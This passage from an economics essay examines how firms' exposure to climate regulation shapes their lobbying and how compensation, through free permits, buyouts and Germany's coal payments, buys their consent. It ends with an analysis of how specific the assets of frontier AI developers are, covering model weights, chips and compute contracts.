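The calculation also cannot fully separate the effect of lobbying from that of other events at the time. The Democrats lost the majority they needed to overcome a filibuster when Senator Edward Kennedy died, and President Obama gave priority to health care. McMahon, in *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*, adds the BP oil spill, and notes that Meng and Rode left out private companies and advocacy groups. Listed firms accounted for about 86% of the spending, so the omission probably has little effect on the total. It may matter more when comparing firms by exposure, because some firms with a lot to lose, such as the coal company Murray Energy, were privately owned.

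### Do clean firms lobby as well?

Delmas and colleagues proposed that spending on climate lobbying follows a U-shaped curve, in which heavy polluters lobby to avoid costs, very clean firms lobby for rules that would hurt their rivals, and firms in between have little reason to lobby. They expected to find many more firms like PG&E and General Electric, which do not fit easily with the idea that climate lobbying is something polluters do.

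Delmas and colleagues tested whether lobbying follows a U-shaped curve, with the lowest and highest emitters spending more than firms in between. For 1,141 firms from 2006 to 2009, they compared each firm's greenhouse gas emissions, including those of its suppliers, with its spending on climate lobbying the following year, holding size, debt and industry constant. The results formed a U, with the least spending at 0.80 million tons of emissions a year. They contrast PG&E, which emitted 4.3 million tons in 2008 and spent $27 million, with Southern Company, a utility that emitted 165 million tons and spent $14 million.

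The study finds a U-shaped relationship between emissions and lobbying spending, but most of its cases fall on the side where spending rises with emissions. Of the 460 cases of a firm lobbying on climate in a given year, at least 348 come from industries where even the cleanest firm that lobbied emitted more than 0.80 million tons. PG&E, which emitted five times that amount, is on this side of the curve. The evidence for the other side therefore comes from at most 112 cases, half of them in oil and gas. The study shows that some relatively clean firms lobby a great deal, but its evidence that spending rises as firms get cleaner is much weaker.

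PG&E was clean compared with other utilities, which may be what mattered to its lobbying. In their 2023 draft, Baehr and colleagues argued that a firm's position relative to its competitors should affect whether it lobbies alone. If a rule would hurt every firm in an industry equally, each can leave the lobbying to a trade association, but a firm that expects to do unusually well or badly has to lobby for itself.

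They measured exposure with an existing database that counts how often two-word phrases about climate come up in the conference calls where listed companies discuss their results with investors. Phrases such as "carbon price" count towards exposure to regulation, others towards business opportunities, and others towards physical damage. The draft covered about 2,215 firms from 2002 to 2020, and the version forthcoming in 2026 covers more than 11,000.

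Firms that talked more about opportunities or regulation than others in their industry were more likely to lobby on climate, and they spent more. In the draft, opportunities had the strongest association with lobbying, followed by regulation. Firms concerned with opportunities tended to approach the Department of Energy, which funds research, while those worried about regulation tended to approach the Environmental Protection Agency. Exposure to floods, heat and storms rarely led to lobbying. This supports Paterson's objection that owners of climate-vulnerable assets have done much less than Colgan, Green and Hale's theory predicts.

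The measure's obvious weakness is that executives may mention electric cars often because investors like to hear about them, even if their firms have little money at stake. Baehr and colleagues compare Ford and General Motors, which supported policies to promote electric vehicles, with Toyota, which lobbied to slow emissions standards because it faced more risk from regulation. Yet in the draft's figures for 2020, Toyota scores 0.13 for regulation, hardly more than General Motors at 0.10, while BMW scores 0.75. The draft also counted any lobbying on energy, fuel, the environment, or clean air and water as climate lobbying, so it could include a dispute over a hazardous waste site.

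### Which side is a firm on?

Lobbying spending alone would make PG&E and Southern Company look like allies, because it doesn't show which side a company is on. Leippold and colleagues used political donations to try to tell supporters of climate policy from opponents. They classed a company's climate lobbying as probably against climate policy if its executives gave at least 75% of their donations to Republicans over three years, and as probably in favour if the money went to Democrats. When the executives' donations were inconclusive, the researchers used those of the company's lobbyists.

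The latest version of their paper, from May 2026, uses reports filed by 4,036 listed American firms between 2001 and 2025. Firms that lobbied on climate spent an average of $267,000 a year opposing climate policy and $195,000 supporting it. More carbon-intensive firms spent more on opposition relative to their assets. A one-standard-deviation increase in carbon intensity was associated with a rise in opposition spending equal to 42% of its average. Among electricity producers, those that burned more coal or gas spent more on opposition, while those with more nuclear power spent more on support. The effect of coal was fairly small, at 9% of the average. Producers with more renewable power did not spend more on support, which is surprising if firms lobby for whatever raises the value of their assets.

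Donations are an indirect way to identify a firm's position, but reading the lobbying reports would be worse. When Leippold and colleagues had a language model classify the reports' descriptions of climate lobbying, more than 76% revealed no position, 20% appeared to support climate policy, and only 4% appeared to oppose it. The two sides were nearly equal when identified by donations. Firms that oppose a popular policy probably have good reason to describe their lobbying vaguely.

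The donation measure also agreed reasonably well with a survey of companies and with the ratings of InfluenceMap, a group that tracks corporate lobbying. But donations can reflect party loyalty rather than a view on climate. Car companies rank second among industries for spending in favour of climate policy, although Leippold and colleagues write that the industry's lobbying has arguably weakened vehicle rules. Pharmaceutical companies also rank near the top, though it is hard to see what they would gain from a carbon price.

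In *Environmental Lobbying, Innovation, and the Green Transition*, Kwon, Lowry and Verardo (2025) used individual lobbyists' donations to identify firms that hire Democrats to lobby for one environmental rule and Republicans to lobby against another. They studied listed American firms from 1999 to 2020 and covered environmental issues in general. They call lobbying for environmental protection green and lobbying against it brown.

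Kwon and colleagues expected green inventors to favour green rules, because stricter rules should increase demand for cleaner technology. Firms with green patents did spend about four times as much on environmental lobbying as other firms with patents. But those that lobbied were about as likely to do brown lobbying (21%) as green lobbying (19%). The number, quality and market value of a firm's green patents barely predicted which side it would take.

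A firm's current business predicted its green lobbying much better than its green patents did. Kwon and colleagues measured how green that business was from the language of company annual reports, and an increase of one standard deviation was associated with about 75% more green lobbying. Current operations accounted for more than 70% of the variation in green lobbying that their model explained, and green patents for at most 3%. They suggest that a patent works like an option, so an oil company can patent a cleaner fuel, keep it in reserve in case regulation comes, and meanwhile lobby to protect its existing business. DuPont similarly found possible CFC substitutes in the 1970s and put them aside after the 1980 election.

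Leippold and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about green patents. In their data, an increase of one standard deviation in green patents more than doubled average spending in favour of climate policy. The two papers count patents differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. Kwon and colleagues mainly used the number of green patents, while Leippold and colleagues used their share of all the firm's patents. For example, an oil company with 200 green patents out of 5,000 has five times as many as a battery company with 40 out of 50, but the battery company depends far more on green technology. If this explanation is right, it is some evidence that the share of a firm's business at stake affects its stance.

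In *Climate Risk Exposure and Firms' Climate Strategies*, Li and Flammer also separated support for climate policy from opposition to it. They found that firms facing more risk from the shift to a low-carbon economy were more likely to oppose climate policy and less likely to cut emissions substantially. Firms facing more physical risk mostly spent money on adapting to it.

The major oil companies have softened their public position on climate policy while their exposure to stranded assets stayed about the same. *Transition, hedge, or resist?* (Green, Hadden and colleagues, 2022) followed the listed oil majors from 2004 to 2019 and coded what their managers told investors about climate policy. The companies became less hostile to it between 2010 and 2018, but none was moving away from fossil fuels. The most ambitious were hedging, adding some low-carbon business while keeping the oil. Green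 and colleagues conclude that oil companies' statements about policy and their investments are not necessarily correlated. Because the study covers so few companies, all heavily exposed, it cannot show whether lower exposure would have made them friendlier to climate policy.

### Emissions are a poor measure of exposure

Several of these studies use emissions to represent what a firm has at stake. Emissions are only part of it, as Meng shows with a simple model of a firm under cap and trade. For each dollar added to the price of carbon, the firm's profit changes by

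extra revenue from higher prices + free permits − emissions − higher cost of inputs

Suppose two manufacturers each emit 10 million tons a year and the carbon price is $20 a ton, so each needs $200 million worth of permits a year. One has loyal customers and recovers $190 million by raising its prices. The other competes with imports and recovers only $50 million. If neither receives free permits and other costs stay the same, the first loses $10 million a year and the second loses $150 million. A nuclear power company may gain, because it can sell electricity at the higher price without buying permits. This would explain why nuclear producers spend more in favour of climate policy.

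Emissions also don't measure how specific a firm's assets are. A factory that could switch cheaply from coal to electricity would lose much less from a strict emissions limit than one that would have to close. Measures based on conference calls might capture some of this difference, because managers know which plants they could convert, but only if they choose to discuss it.

Firm size causes a different problem. Large firms emit more and spend more on lobbying, and they would do both even if exposure had no effect on politics. Delmas and colleagues controlled for assets, while Leippold and colleagues divided lobbying by assets. The choice can change which firms appear to lobby harder. If a company with $100 billion in assets spends $10 million on lobbying and one with $1 billion spends $500,000, the larger company spends 20 times as much, but the smaller one spends five times as much relative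 to its assets.

Small firms may also leave lobbying to a trade association, so a study of individual firms' reports would miss them. Leippold and colleagues tried to correct for this by dividing each association's climate lobbying among its members according to revenue. This added about 13% to firms' own spending against climate policy and 4% to their spending in favour. But revenue is a poor guide to which members asked for the lobbying. A small coal producer might care more about a climate bill than any other member and still be assigned only a tiny share of the association's lobbying.

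### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

Firms choose what to own, so their exposure to regulation is not random. A company confident of its influence in Washington may build a coal plant that a less confident company would avoid, so political strength could lead to exposure as well as the reverse. Leippold and colleagues make the related point that firms expecting to delay regulation may put off cutting their emissions and so have more to lose later.

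Exposed firms may also differ from others in ways that affect lobbying, such as being older, having better contacts or being based in states where politicians already oppose climate policy. *Fighting the Future* (Finnegan and Meckling, 2026) links business opposition to short-term investors, so two companies with the same oil fields might take different positions because they have different shareholders. Most of these studies compare firms in the same industry and year, but researchers can only control for differences they can measure. Delmas and colleagues used the previous year's emissions because this year's lobbying cannot change them. That doesn't help much if a firm has lobbied steadily for twenty years, since its earlier lobbying could have affected those emissions.

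Kwon and colleagues came closest to an experiment by studying a period, from December 2009 to March 2012, when the American patent office offered faster review for green patents. Firms that already had green research programmes obtained more green patents as a result, but they did not do more green lobbying or less brown lobbying. This is good evidence that green patents do not by themselves change a firm's politics. But the faster review made inventing easier without posing a new threat to the firms' existing assets.

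Meng's data could also be used to compare lobbying by manufacturers just above and just below the threshold for free permits. The two groups were probably much alike, but the bill would have treated them very differently. The comparison would therefore be a fair test of whether exposure causes lobbying, though firms might also have lobbied over the threshold itself. Meng compared the groups only to check that investors understood the bill.

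### Dollars at stake or share of value?

Meng's γ is the closest measure in these studies to exposure as a share of firm value. Share prices reflect whatever investors know about a firm's other uses for its assets and its possible gains from the rule, so γ includes both. It measures the effect on shareholders, which is larger than the effect on the whole firm if the firm has debt. But when Meng compared the bill's effects with lobbying, he multiplied γ by the firm's market value to get a loss or gain in dollars. A 1% loss at a company worth $300 billion then counts the same as a 60% loss at a company worth $5 billion.

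The dollar results are consistent with firms lobbying when a campaign would save them more than it costs. They are not evidence that the firm facing a 60% loss would lobby harder than the much larger firm facing a 1% loss. Testing that would require checking whether lobbying rises with γ among firms of similar market value. The estimates for individual firms may be too rough for this, especially for small firms, whose share prices vary more for unrelated reasons.

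Leippold and colleagues provide a less direct comparison. Coal producers generally depend on one product, while the oil and gas industry includes some of the largest companies in the world. Coal companies lobbied against climate policy in 33% of the quarters studied, and oil and gas companies in 27%. In the quarters when they lobbied, coal companies spent an average of $210,000 and oil and gas companies $420,000. Since the big oil companies are many times larger than any American coal producer, coal companies probably spent more relative to their size. One would expect this if the share of value at stake affects how often a firm fights and its total wealth affects how much it can spend. But this compares only two industries, and coal also emits more carbon per unit of energy and had been losing customers to gas for years.

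## When do firms accept rules that reduce the value of their assets?

Making aluminium takes a lot of electricity, and the Waxman–Markey climate bill of 2009 would have made electricity from coal more expensive. Noranda, an American aluminium producer, lobbied against the bill and threatened to move to Mexico. Alcoa, a much larger competitor, urged Congress to pass it.

A firm may support a rule that raises its costs, or at least stay silent, if its rivals would lose more or if someone compensates it for the loss. In the exposure formula, both benefits count as gains (*g*), and they can turn a large gross loss into a small net loss or even a profit.

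### When rivals lose more

Amanda Kennard argued in 2020 that some firms support climate rules to impose costs on domestic competitors. Compliance costs vary within an industry because some firms have newer equipment or cleaner local electricity, advantages Kennard calls green capital. A carbon price raises a clean firm's costs, but it also raises the market price of the firm's product and shifts sales away from dirtier firms.

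Suppose two smelters are the only sellers of a metal. Each spends $1,000 to make a tonne. The price starts at $2,200 a tonne and falls by $10 for every thousand tonnes they sell between them. Each chooses its most profitable output given what the other produces. A carbon rule then adds $30 a tonne to the cleaner smelter's costs and $120 to the dirtier one's.

| | Either smelter before the rule | Cleaner smelter after | Dirtier smelter after |
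|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per tonne | $1,000 | $1,030 | $1,120 |
| Output (tonnes) | 40,000 | 42,000 | 33,000 |
| Price per tonne | $1,400 | $1,450 | $1,450 |
| Profit | $16.0 million | $17.6 million | $10.9 million |

The cleaner smelter spends $30 more on each tonne but sells it for $50 more, because its rival has cut output. It also sells more metal, and its profit rises by 10%.

The difference in costs has to be large for this to work. With only two firms, the cleaner one gains if the rule adds more than twice as much to its rival's costs as to its own. If the dirtier smelter's costs rose by $45 a tonne instead of $120, the cleaner smelter's profit would fall to $15.6 million. Foreign producers that escape the rule raise the threshold. In Kennard's model, a firm gains when

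average added cost of its domestic rivals ÷ its own added cost > *N* ÷ (*M* − 1)

where *M* is the number of domestic firms and *N* is the number of all firms in the market, foreign ones included. Adding one foreign producer to the two smelters raises the threshold from two to three. But in an industry of ten domestic firms and no imports, it is only 10 ÷ 9, so a firm would gain if the rule cost its average rival just 11% more than itself.

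Kennard tested the argument on 8,216 listed American firms in 276 industries. A firm counted as a supporter of Waxman–Markey if it reported lobbying and had also publicly endorsed the bill. Kennard estimated competitors' costs from their locations, using the share of them in areas where power stations burned a lot of coal and the share in areas with coal reserves. When either share was one standard deviation higher, a firm's chance of lobbying for the bill was about 70% above the base rate. Few firms lobbied for the bill, so the absolute difference is small. If the base rate were 1 in 100, for example, the higher rate would be 1.7 in 100. Location is also a rough guide to the costs of a company with plants in many places.

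Multinationals that made finished goods were more likely to support the bill than those at earlier stages of production. Kennard argues that this is because these firms can buy parts abroad, while a carbon price makes parts more expensive for rivals that buy at home.

The electricity company Xcel Energy seems to have discovered this kind of advantage by accident. It opposed a renewable energy standard that Colorado voters approved in 2004, then found that it burdened competitors with old gas plants much more heavily. In 2007 Xcel joined the successful campaign for a stricter standard.

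### Alcoa and Noranda

Alcoa and Noranda faced different costs. According to Noranda's annual report for 2008, the company had agreed to buy nearly all the power for its smelter at New Madrid, Missouri, from the utility AmerenUE until 2020. *In Areas Fueled by Coal, Climate Bill Sends Chill* (Barringer, 2009) reported that coal supplied 80% of Missouri's electricity. An AmerenUE manager told Barringer that a carbon price of $30 a ton could double the utility's cost of producing a megawatt-hour from $30 to $60. It takes roughly 15 megawatt-hours to make a tonne of aluminium, so Noranda's costs might have risen by $450 a tonne, nearly a third of the metal's price at the end of 2008.

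Alcoa used a good deal of hydroelectric power, some of it from its own dams, although it ran its Warrick smelter in Indiana on coal. It also had less at stake in the United States than its size suggests. According to its 2009 annual report, about 60% of its smelting capacity was abroad, and more than half of its American capacity was idle at the end of that year.

But Alcoa probably would not have profited much from Noranda's troubles. Aluminium sells at a world price, and the New Madrid smelter made less than 1% of the world's supply. If it had closed, foreign smelters could easily have replaced its output.

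Alcoa had also sought help through a coalition of manufacturers, which told Congress in March 2009 that production could move overseas unless the government provided tax breaks or other subsidies (FloorDaily, *Trade Group Warns Against New Global Warming Rules*, 2009). The bill that reached the House in June offered free emission permits to energy-intensive manufacturers with foreign competitors. In a joint letter on the day of the vote, United Steelworkers and Alcoa (2009) urged every member to vote yes but said the bill still needed improvements. Kennard found little connection between such manufacturers' support for the bill and their rivals' costs, and suggested that the special provisions for these manufacturers might be the reason. Alcoa's support therefore probably owed at least as much to compensation as to rivalry.

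### Free permits for opponents

Waxman–Markey would have issued roughly 5.5 billion permits for 2016, worth $110 billion at $20 a ton. It would have given away about 85% of permits in its early years. Many would have gone to local electricity distributors, which would have had to use them to hold down customers' bills, and others to manufacturers, refiners and coal-burning power companies.

The free permits probably won some votes. Rick Boucher, who represented a coal-mining district in Virginia, negotiated for them on behalf of electricity companies and then voted for the bill, which passed 219 to 212. But Noranda and others who stood to receive permits still opposed it. AIST's *AMMA Expresses Concern over EPA Analysis of Climate Legislation* describes a letter in which a metals industry group called the provisions for energy-intensive manufacturers inadequate.

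Meng and Rode, who estimated that lobbying had reduced the bill's chances, suggested that governments could use free permits better by aiming them at the firms most likely to oppose a bill (Fernandez, 2019, *First-of-its-kind study quantifies the effects of political lobbying*). In the earlier cap-and-trade example, two manufacturers would lose $10 million and $150 million a year. If the government divides permits worth $160 million equally between them, the first gains $70 million overall and the second still loses $70 million. If it gives the first $10 million in permits and the second $150 million, neither loses anything. Meng and Rode's suggestion is an inference from lobbying data, and they had no actual case of such targeting to study. If governments gave permits to whoever complained, firms that would otherwise have stayed quiet would have a good reason to complain.

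Permits can also reduce support for a rule. In Kennard's model, reducing the dirtier firm's costs can weaken the cleaner firm's support so much that the government adopts a weaker rule. Suppose the dirtier smelter received permits worth $90 for every tonne of metal it made. The rule would then add $30 a tonne to each smelter's costs, and the cleaner one would earn $15.2 million, less than it earned with no rule. The government could avoid this by giving the dirtier smelter a fixed number of permits, however much metal it made. Waxman–Markey instead tied manufacturers' permits to their output, to discourage them from moving production abroad.

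### Buying out slave owners and tobacco growers

When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, it paid £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, to the owners of people whom the law had treated as property. Officials had valued the owners' claims at about £45 million, so the cash covered a little less than half. The enslaved people received nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners without wages until 1838, which made up part of the rest of the owners' claims.

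Fairly good evidence suggests that paying the slave owners reduced their opposition. Owners in a colony could not collect until its legislature had passed an acceptable abolition law, and colonial legislatures that had resisted reform for years soon passed such laws. But the owners' position was already weakening, and they might have settled for less. Enslaved people in Jamaica had staged a large revolt in 1831, and the parliamentary reform of 1832 had abolished many of the seats that gave the owners influence. The government had first offered them a loan of £15 million, which it changed to a gift of £20 million after they objected.

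In the United States, bargaining over slavery failed. The main programme to compensate owners covered only the District of Columbia, where Congress paid an average of up to $300 for each person freed in 1862. Colgan, Green and Hale's *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* is therefore misleading when it says that owners received compensation in the slave states that stayed in the Union. President Lincoln offered those states federal money as well, but most of their congressmen turned him down. One of their objections was that the money was only promised, since Congress had not set any aside.

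When Congress abolished tobacco quotas in 2004, it committed to compensating quota owners and growers. A quota was the right to sell a given amount of tobacco. The federal government had used quotas since the 1930s to limit sales and keep prices high, which made them valuable assets that owners could rent out. Congress agreed to pay about $9.6 billion over ten years, collected from tobacco manufacturers and importers. Quota owners received $7 a pound and growers $3 a pound, so a farmer who owned and grew a quota of 10,000 pounds received $100,000. Recipients who did not want to wait could sell their future payments to a bank.

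Growers' organisations had lobbied for the buyout, partly because the government had cut the main quotas by about half since 1997. The payment therefore bought their consent to ending the quota system, but there is much less evidence that it made them more willing to accept rules against smoking. Growers who stayed in business could now plant as much as they liked, and their farms were still worth more if people smoked. The Senate had voted to combine the buyout with regulation of tobacco by the Food and Drug Administration, but the final law left out the regulation. When Congress gave the agency that power in 2009, both of North Carolina's senators voted against it.

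### Germany's payments for closing coal plants

In 2020 Germany decided to stop burning coal for electricity by 2038. Its two main producers of power from lignite, a soft brown coal, were to receive €4.35 billion for closing early: €2.6 billion for RWE and €1.75 billion for LEAG. The government also promised up to €40 billion for coal regions and an allowance for older workers who lost their jobs.

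RWE's chief executive initially asked for €1.2 billion to €1.5 billion per gigawatt of capacity, according to Clean Energy Wire's *RWE substantiates claims billion euro coal plant compensation*. The company settled for about a third of that. It promised not to sue over the phase-out and agreed to take the money in 15 equal yearly instalments, as RWE (2021) announced when it signed the contract. At the 7.5% discount rate Germany used in its calculations, those instalments were worth only about €1.5 billion at the start.

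Whether RWE's €2.6 billion compensation was fair depends heavily on its extra mine costs, which RWE was best placed to know. RWE (2020) put its loss at about €3.5 billion, excluding lost profits but including €2 billion in extra costs at its mines. Matthes, Hermann and Mendelevitch (2020), in *Assessment of the planned compensation payments for decommissioning German lignite power plants*, calculated that the compensation could be justified if the mine costs were €2 billion, but was about €0.9 billion too high if they were €1 billion. They thought LEAG's payment was about €1 billion too high in any case.

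The German government's own estimates were also generous. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024) reports that the European Commission doubted Germany's assumption that the plants would otherwise have run for another 48 to 70 years. The Commission also questioned Germany's use of 2018 price projections, because the price of carbon permits had risen since then. A company has good reason to encourage such assumptions when it expects compensation, and to play down the same loss when it talks to its shareholders.

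RWE's share price rose about 5% on reports of the payment, to its highest level since late 2014, as Clean Energy Wire noted. The increase suggests that investors had expected a smaller payment. It doesn't show that the phase-out made RWE better off, because investors had known for a year that the phase-out was coming.

In October 2022 RWE agreed to close all its coal plants by 2030, eight years earlier than planned. BMWK's *Federal Minister for Economic Affairs and Climate Action Robert Habeck, North Rhine-Westphalia* (2022), a statement from the German economics ministry, confirms that RWE received no extra compensation. The company was allowed to run two units until March 2024 instead of shutting them at the end of 2022, when electricity prices were very high. But RWE had demanded billions for earlier closures, and it gave up its last eight years of coal power for little or nothing. Either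 those years were no longer worth much, or the original payment had been generous enough to cover them.

Negotiated payments also reward owners for holding out. Colgan and colleagues point out that an emitter will refuse a deal today if it expects a better one later. Germany handled this problem better for hard-coal plants by holding auctions from 2020 to 2026, in which owners competed to close their plants for the lowest payment. The maximum payment fell over time, and owners still operating after the auctions would have to close without compensation. In the first auction, owners agreed to close 4.8 gigawatts for about €317 million, or €66 million a gigawatt, compared with more than €400 million a gigawatt for RWE's lignite. The lignite price includes mine costs, so the comparison is unfair to RWE, but competition probably explains part of the difference. An auction would have been harder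 to run for lignite because two companies owned about 90% of the capacity.

The companies had to trust the government to keep paying. A contract helped, because a later government could not cancel it as easily as an ordinary subsidy. But RWE still had to wait until December 2023 for the European Commission to approve its payments, and LEAG until November 2025. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG* explains that a formula will determine LEAG's lost profits only when each plant closes. This makes it harder for LEAG to exaggerate its losses, but it has given up its plants without knowing exactly how much it will receive.

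### Claims under investment treaties

A company offered no compensation can sometimes demand payment under an investment treaty. These treaties let foreign investors bring arbitration claims against a government that treats their investments unfairly or takes them without compensation. The Energy Charter Treaty, signed in 1994, gives this right to investors in energy, including coal, oil and gas.

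Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Coal Ransom*, which summarises a campaign report, blames the Energy Charter Treaty for the high price of Germany's coal exit, because the companies gave up their right to sue under it. The economics ministry said it had taken this waiver into account, according to Clean Energy Wire's *NGOs obtain govt calculations coal exit compensations, say sums are too high*. But the think tank Ember later obtained the government's formula and found that it produced almost exactly the agreed compensation of €4.35 billion, which leaves little room for an extra payment for the waiver. The treaty mattered more for LEAG, which had Czech owners, than for RWE, because a German company cannot normally use an investment treaty against Germany.

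In 2019 the Dutch government banned coal power from 2030 and offered most owners no compensation beyond the time to adjust. RWE, which had opened a large coal plant there four years earlier, sued under the Energy Charter Treaty and claimed about €1.4 billion. It promised not to sue Germany, which did pay it compensation. This is only one firm, and its Dutch plant was much newer than most of its German ones, but it is some of the better evidence that compensation affects how a company responds. RWE dropped the Dutch claim in 2023, after German courts had ruled against such cases within the European Union.

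A claim under an investment treaty reduces a company's expected loss by an unpredictable amount. In 2022 a tribunal ordered Italy to pay the British company Rockhopper about €190 million plus interest because a ban on drilling near the coast had blocked its oil field. Another panel annulled the award in 2025. If a rule would cost a foreign-owned plant €1 billion and the owner has a 30% chance of winning €600 million, the claim reduces the owner's expected loss by €180 million before legal fees. The owner would then want at least that much in return for dropping the claim and cooperating. The European Union left the Energy Charter Treaty in 2025, but the treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a member leaves.

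### Predicting from the net loss

These cases suggest that a firm's gross loss is a poor guide to its final position on a rule. The cleaner smelter in the example faces higher costs on every tonne but should still support the rule. RWE's estimated loss of €3.5 billion was about 19% of its market value at the time, but after the €2.6 billion payment the remaining loss was about 5%. The 5% figure is rough because it ignores lost profits and the delay in payment, but it fits RWE's decision to sign much better than 19% does. DuPont's expected profits from CFC substitutes likewise made its net loss much smaller than the value of its CFC business.

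The net loss is harder to use for prediction because it depends partly on what the firm does. British slave owners and German coal companies had to object before anyone offered to pay them. A firm with a large gross loss and a government that might compensate it is therefore likely to resist at first and settle later. Its early opposition shows that it wants better terms, but may be weak evidence of whether it would accept the rule once it had them.

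## What are a frontier AI developer's main assets, and could they be put to other uses?

Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in November 2026, but the company owns very little equipment and rents nearly all its computing power. In the first half of the year, it earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $482 million on capital such as buildings and machines (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Its shareholders paid mostly for the profit from models it has not yet trained.

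Much of the public detail about developers' finances comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come mostly from investors and the press. Neither company reports what its assets would fetch in another use, so the levels of specificity in the table are judgements. Some depend on how many developers a rule restricts. If a rule restricts only one developer, rivals can still take over that developer's assets, as one carmaker could take over another's rail cars in Williamson's example. Customers are the exception, because a developer is more likely to keep them if its rivals face the same rule.

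| Asset | Next-best use | Specificity if a rule restricts one developer | Specificity if it restricts all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Other tasks, or training a smaller model | Low if the rule bans one task, close to 1 if it bans the model | The same |
| Chips and data centres | Running existing models, other cloud computing | Low | Medium to high |
| Computing contracts | Other work, or subletting if the contract allows it | Medium | Very high |
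| Research staff and know-how | Rival developers, other software, finance | Low for the staff, high for the company | Medium for the staff, high for the company |
| Data | Licensing to other developers | Medium | High |
| Customers and brand | Selling other software or rivals' models | High | Low to medium |
| Expected profits from future models | Almost none | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |

### Model weights age quickly

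A model's weights are a file that the developer can copy at almost no cost. Developers do not publish what their weights are worth, and the value is hard to estimate from their accounts because companies generally record the cost of training as research spending rather than an asset. Payne-Mann and Sloan found the same gap in the accounts of other knowledge-based companies.

A developer can use the same model weights to write software, answer medical questions and look for security flaws. A rule against one of these uses would leave the others, so the weights would keep much of their value. A rule against running the model at all would make the weights almost worthless, except perhaps for training a smaller model that the rule allowed.

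Even without regulation, model weights lose their value quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and by early November its successor, GPT-6 Astra, was the company's most capable general-purpose model (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026 but grew only 45% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to Anthropic models that users disliked and to competition from Astra, though he notes that others blame seasonal effects. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

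If the profit from a model halves every three months, the developer earns half of the model's lifetime profit in the first three months and 94% in the first year. A ban announced a year ahead would then strand only 6% of the value of a model released on the day of the announcement, so the developer would have little to lose on its existing models. ExxonMobil's proved reserves, by contrast, would last about 13 years at its 2024 rate of production.

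A limit on training could even make existing weights more valuable, because weights lose value mainly when better models appear. If the profit in the example halved every year instead of every three months, the model would earn four times as much over its life. But the gain would go to whichever developers had the best models when the limit began, and it would not last if foreign competitors could keep training.

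### Chips can move, but perhaps not all at once

xAI built the Colossus data centres in Memphis to train its own Grok models. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, disclosed in May 2026 that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month to use them until May 2029, according to inter.capital. The chips xAI bought for itself were therefore valuable to a direct competitor. The same chips can also run existing models for customers, rank advertisements or simulate the weather, so a rule that restricted a single developer would probably do little to reduce the value of its chips.

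A chip would lose more of its value under a rule that restricted every developer than under one that restricted a single developer. Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run, so the owner earns $2. If one developer has to give it up and another will pay $2.80, the owner loses 10% of those earnings. If all developers reduce their demand at once and the rent falls to $1.50, the owner loses 75%. The chip's specificity is therefore 0.1 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

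Something like this happened to graphics cards in 2022. Owners had used them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, by performing calculations in return for coins. That September, Ethereum stopped using mining, and all its miners lost that income at once. Used cards sold for much less than they had a year earlier, although cryptocurrency prices had already fallen sharply before the change. Some miners found another use for their expertise. CoreWeave, which began as an Ethereum miner, became a large supplier of computing power to AI developers.

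Some chips also suit fewer buyers than others. In June 2026, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a planned debt deal of about $36 billion to buy TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and lease them to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom would protect lenders holding the safest class of the debt against a fall in the chips' resale value. Lenders probably wanted this protection because they were not sure that anyone else would pay a good price for used TPUs.

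According to Tully, chips and related equipment make up about 80% of the cost of a data centre. Alphabet depreciates its servers over six years, and Meta over five and a half. Chips therefore last longer than a model's weights but not nearly as long as an oil field, and a rule with five years' notice would strand few of those in use today. The building and its power connection last longer, and both can be used for ordinary cloud computing.

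### Contracts that outlast the work

Anthropic rents its computing power, so it has large debts to suppliers instead of large data centres. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion for cloud computing and up to $750 billion including chip leases, while Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion.

The share of its spending commitments that Anthropic could escape matters more than the total. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) classes $441.7 billion of them as non-cancelable. That amount includes minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the computing power. Anthropic can end these contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. A law that stopped Anthropic from training models would not be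 a breach by the supplier, so Anthropic would probably still owe the payments unless the contracts make an exception for changes in the law.

A lease with no other use is worse than a machine with no other use, because the company loses the lease's value and still has to pay the rent. Suppose a developer has agreed to pay $40 billion a year for computing power that it expects to turn into $50 billion of income. The contract is worth $10 billion a year to it. If a rule stops the planned work and the developer can sublet the computing power for only $20 billion, the contract now costs it $20 billion a year. The developer has lost $30 billion a year on a contract that was worth $10 billion a year, so the contract's specificity is 3. The exposure formula doesn't allow for this, because it rules out asset values below zero.

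Spread evenly over ten years, Anthropic's non-cancelable contracts would cost $44 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion at an annual rate. At a 10% discount rate, the contract payments have a present value of about $271 billion, and they magnify shareholders' losses as debt would. If a rule cut the company's value before these payments by 40%, a $1.5 trillion shareholder stake would fall by about 47%. The actual contracts vary in length, with some as long as 20 years, so these figures are only a rough guide.

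Some contracts are much easier to leave. Either side could end the original SpaceX agreement with 90 days' notice, which would leave Anthropic owing about $3.75 billion instead of up to $45 billion. But if SpaceX ended it, Anthropic might have to move to other suppliers in an emergency, which PitchBook estimated would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. Anthropic has written software that moves work between several makers' chips, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). This makes the company less dependent on any one supplier, but it wouldn't help against a rule that applied regardless of which chips the company used.

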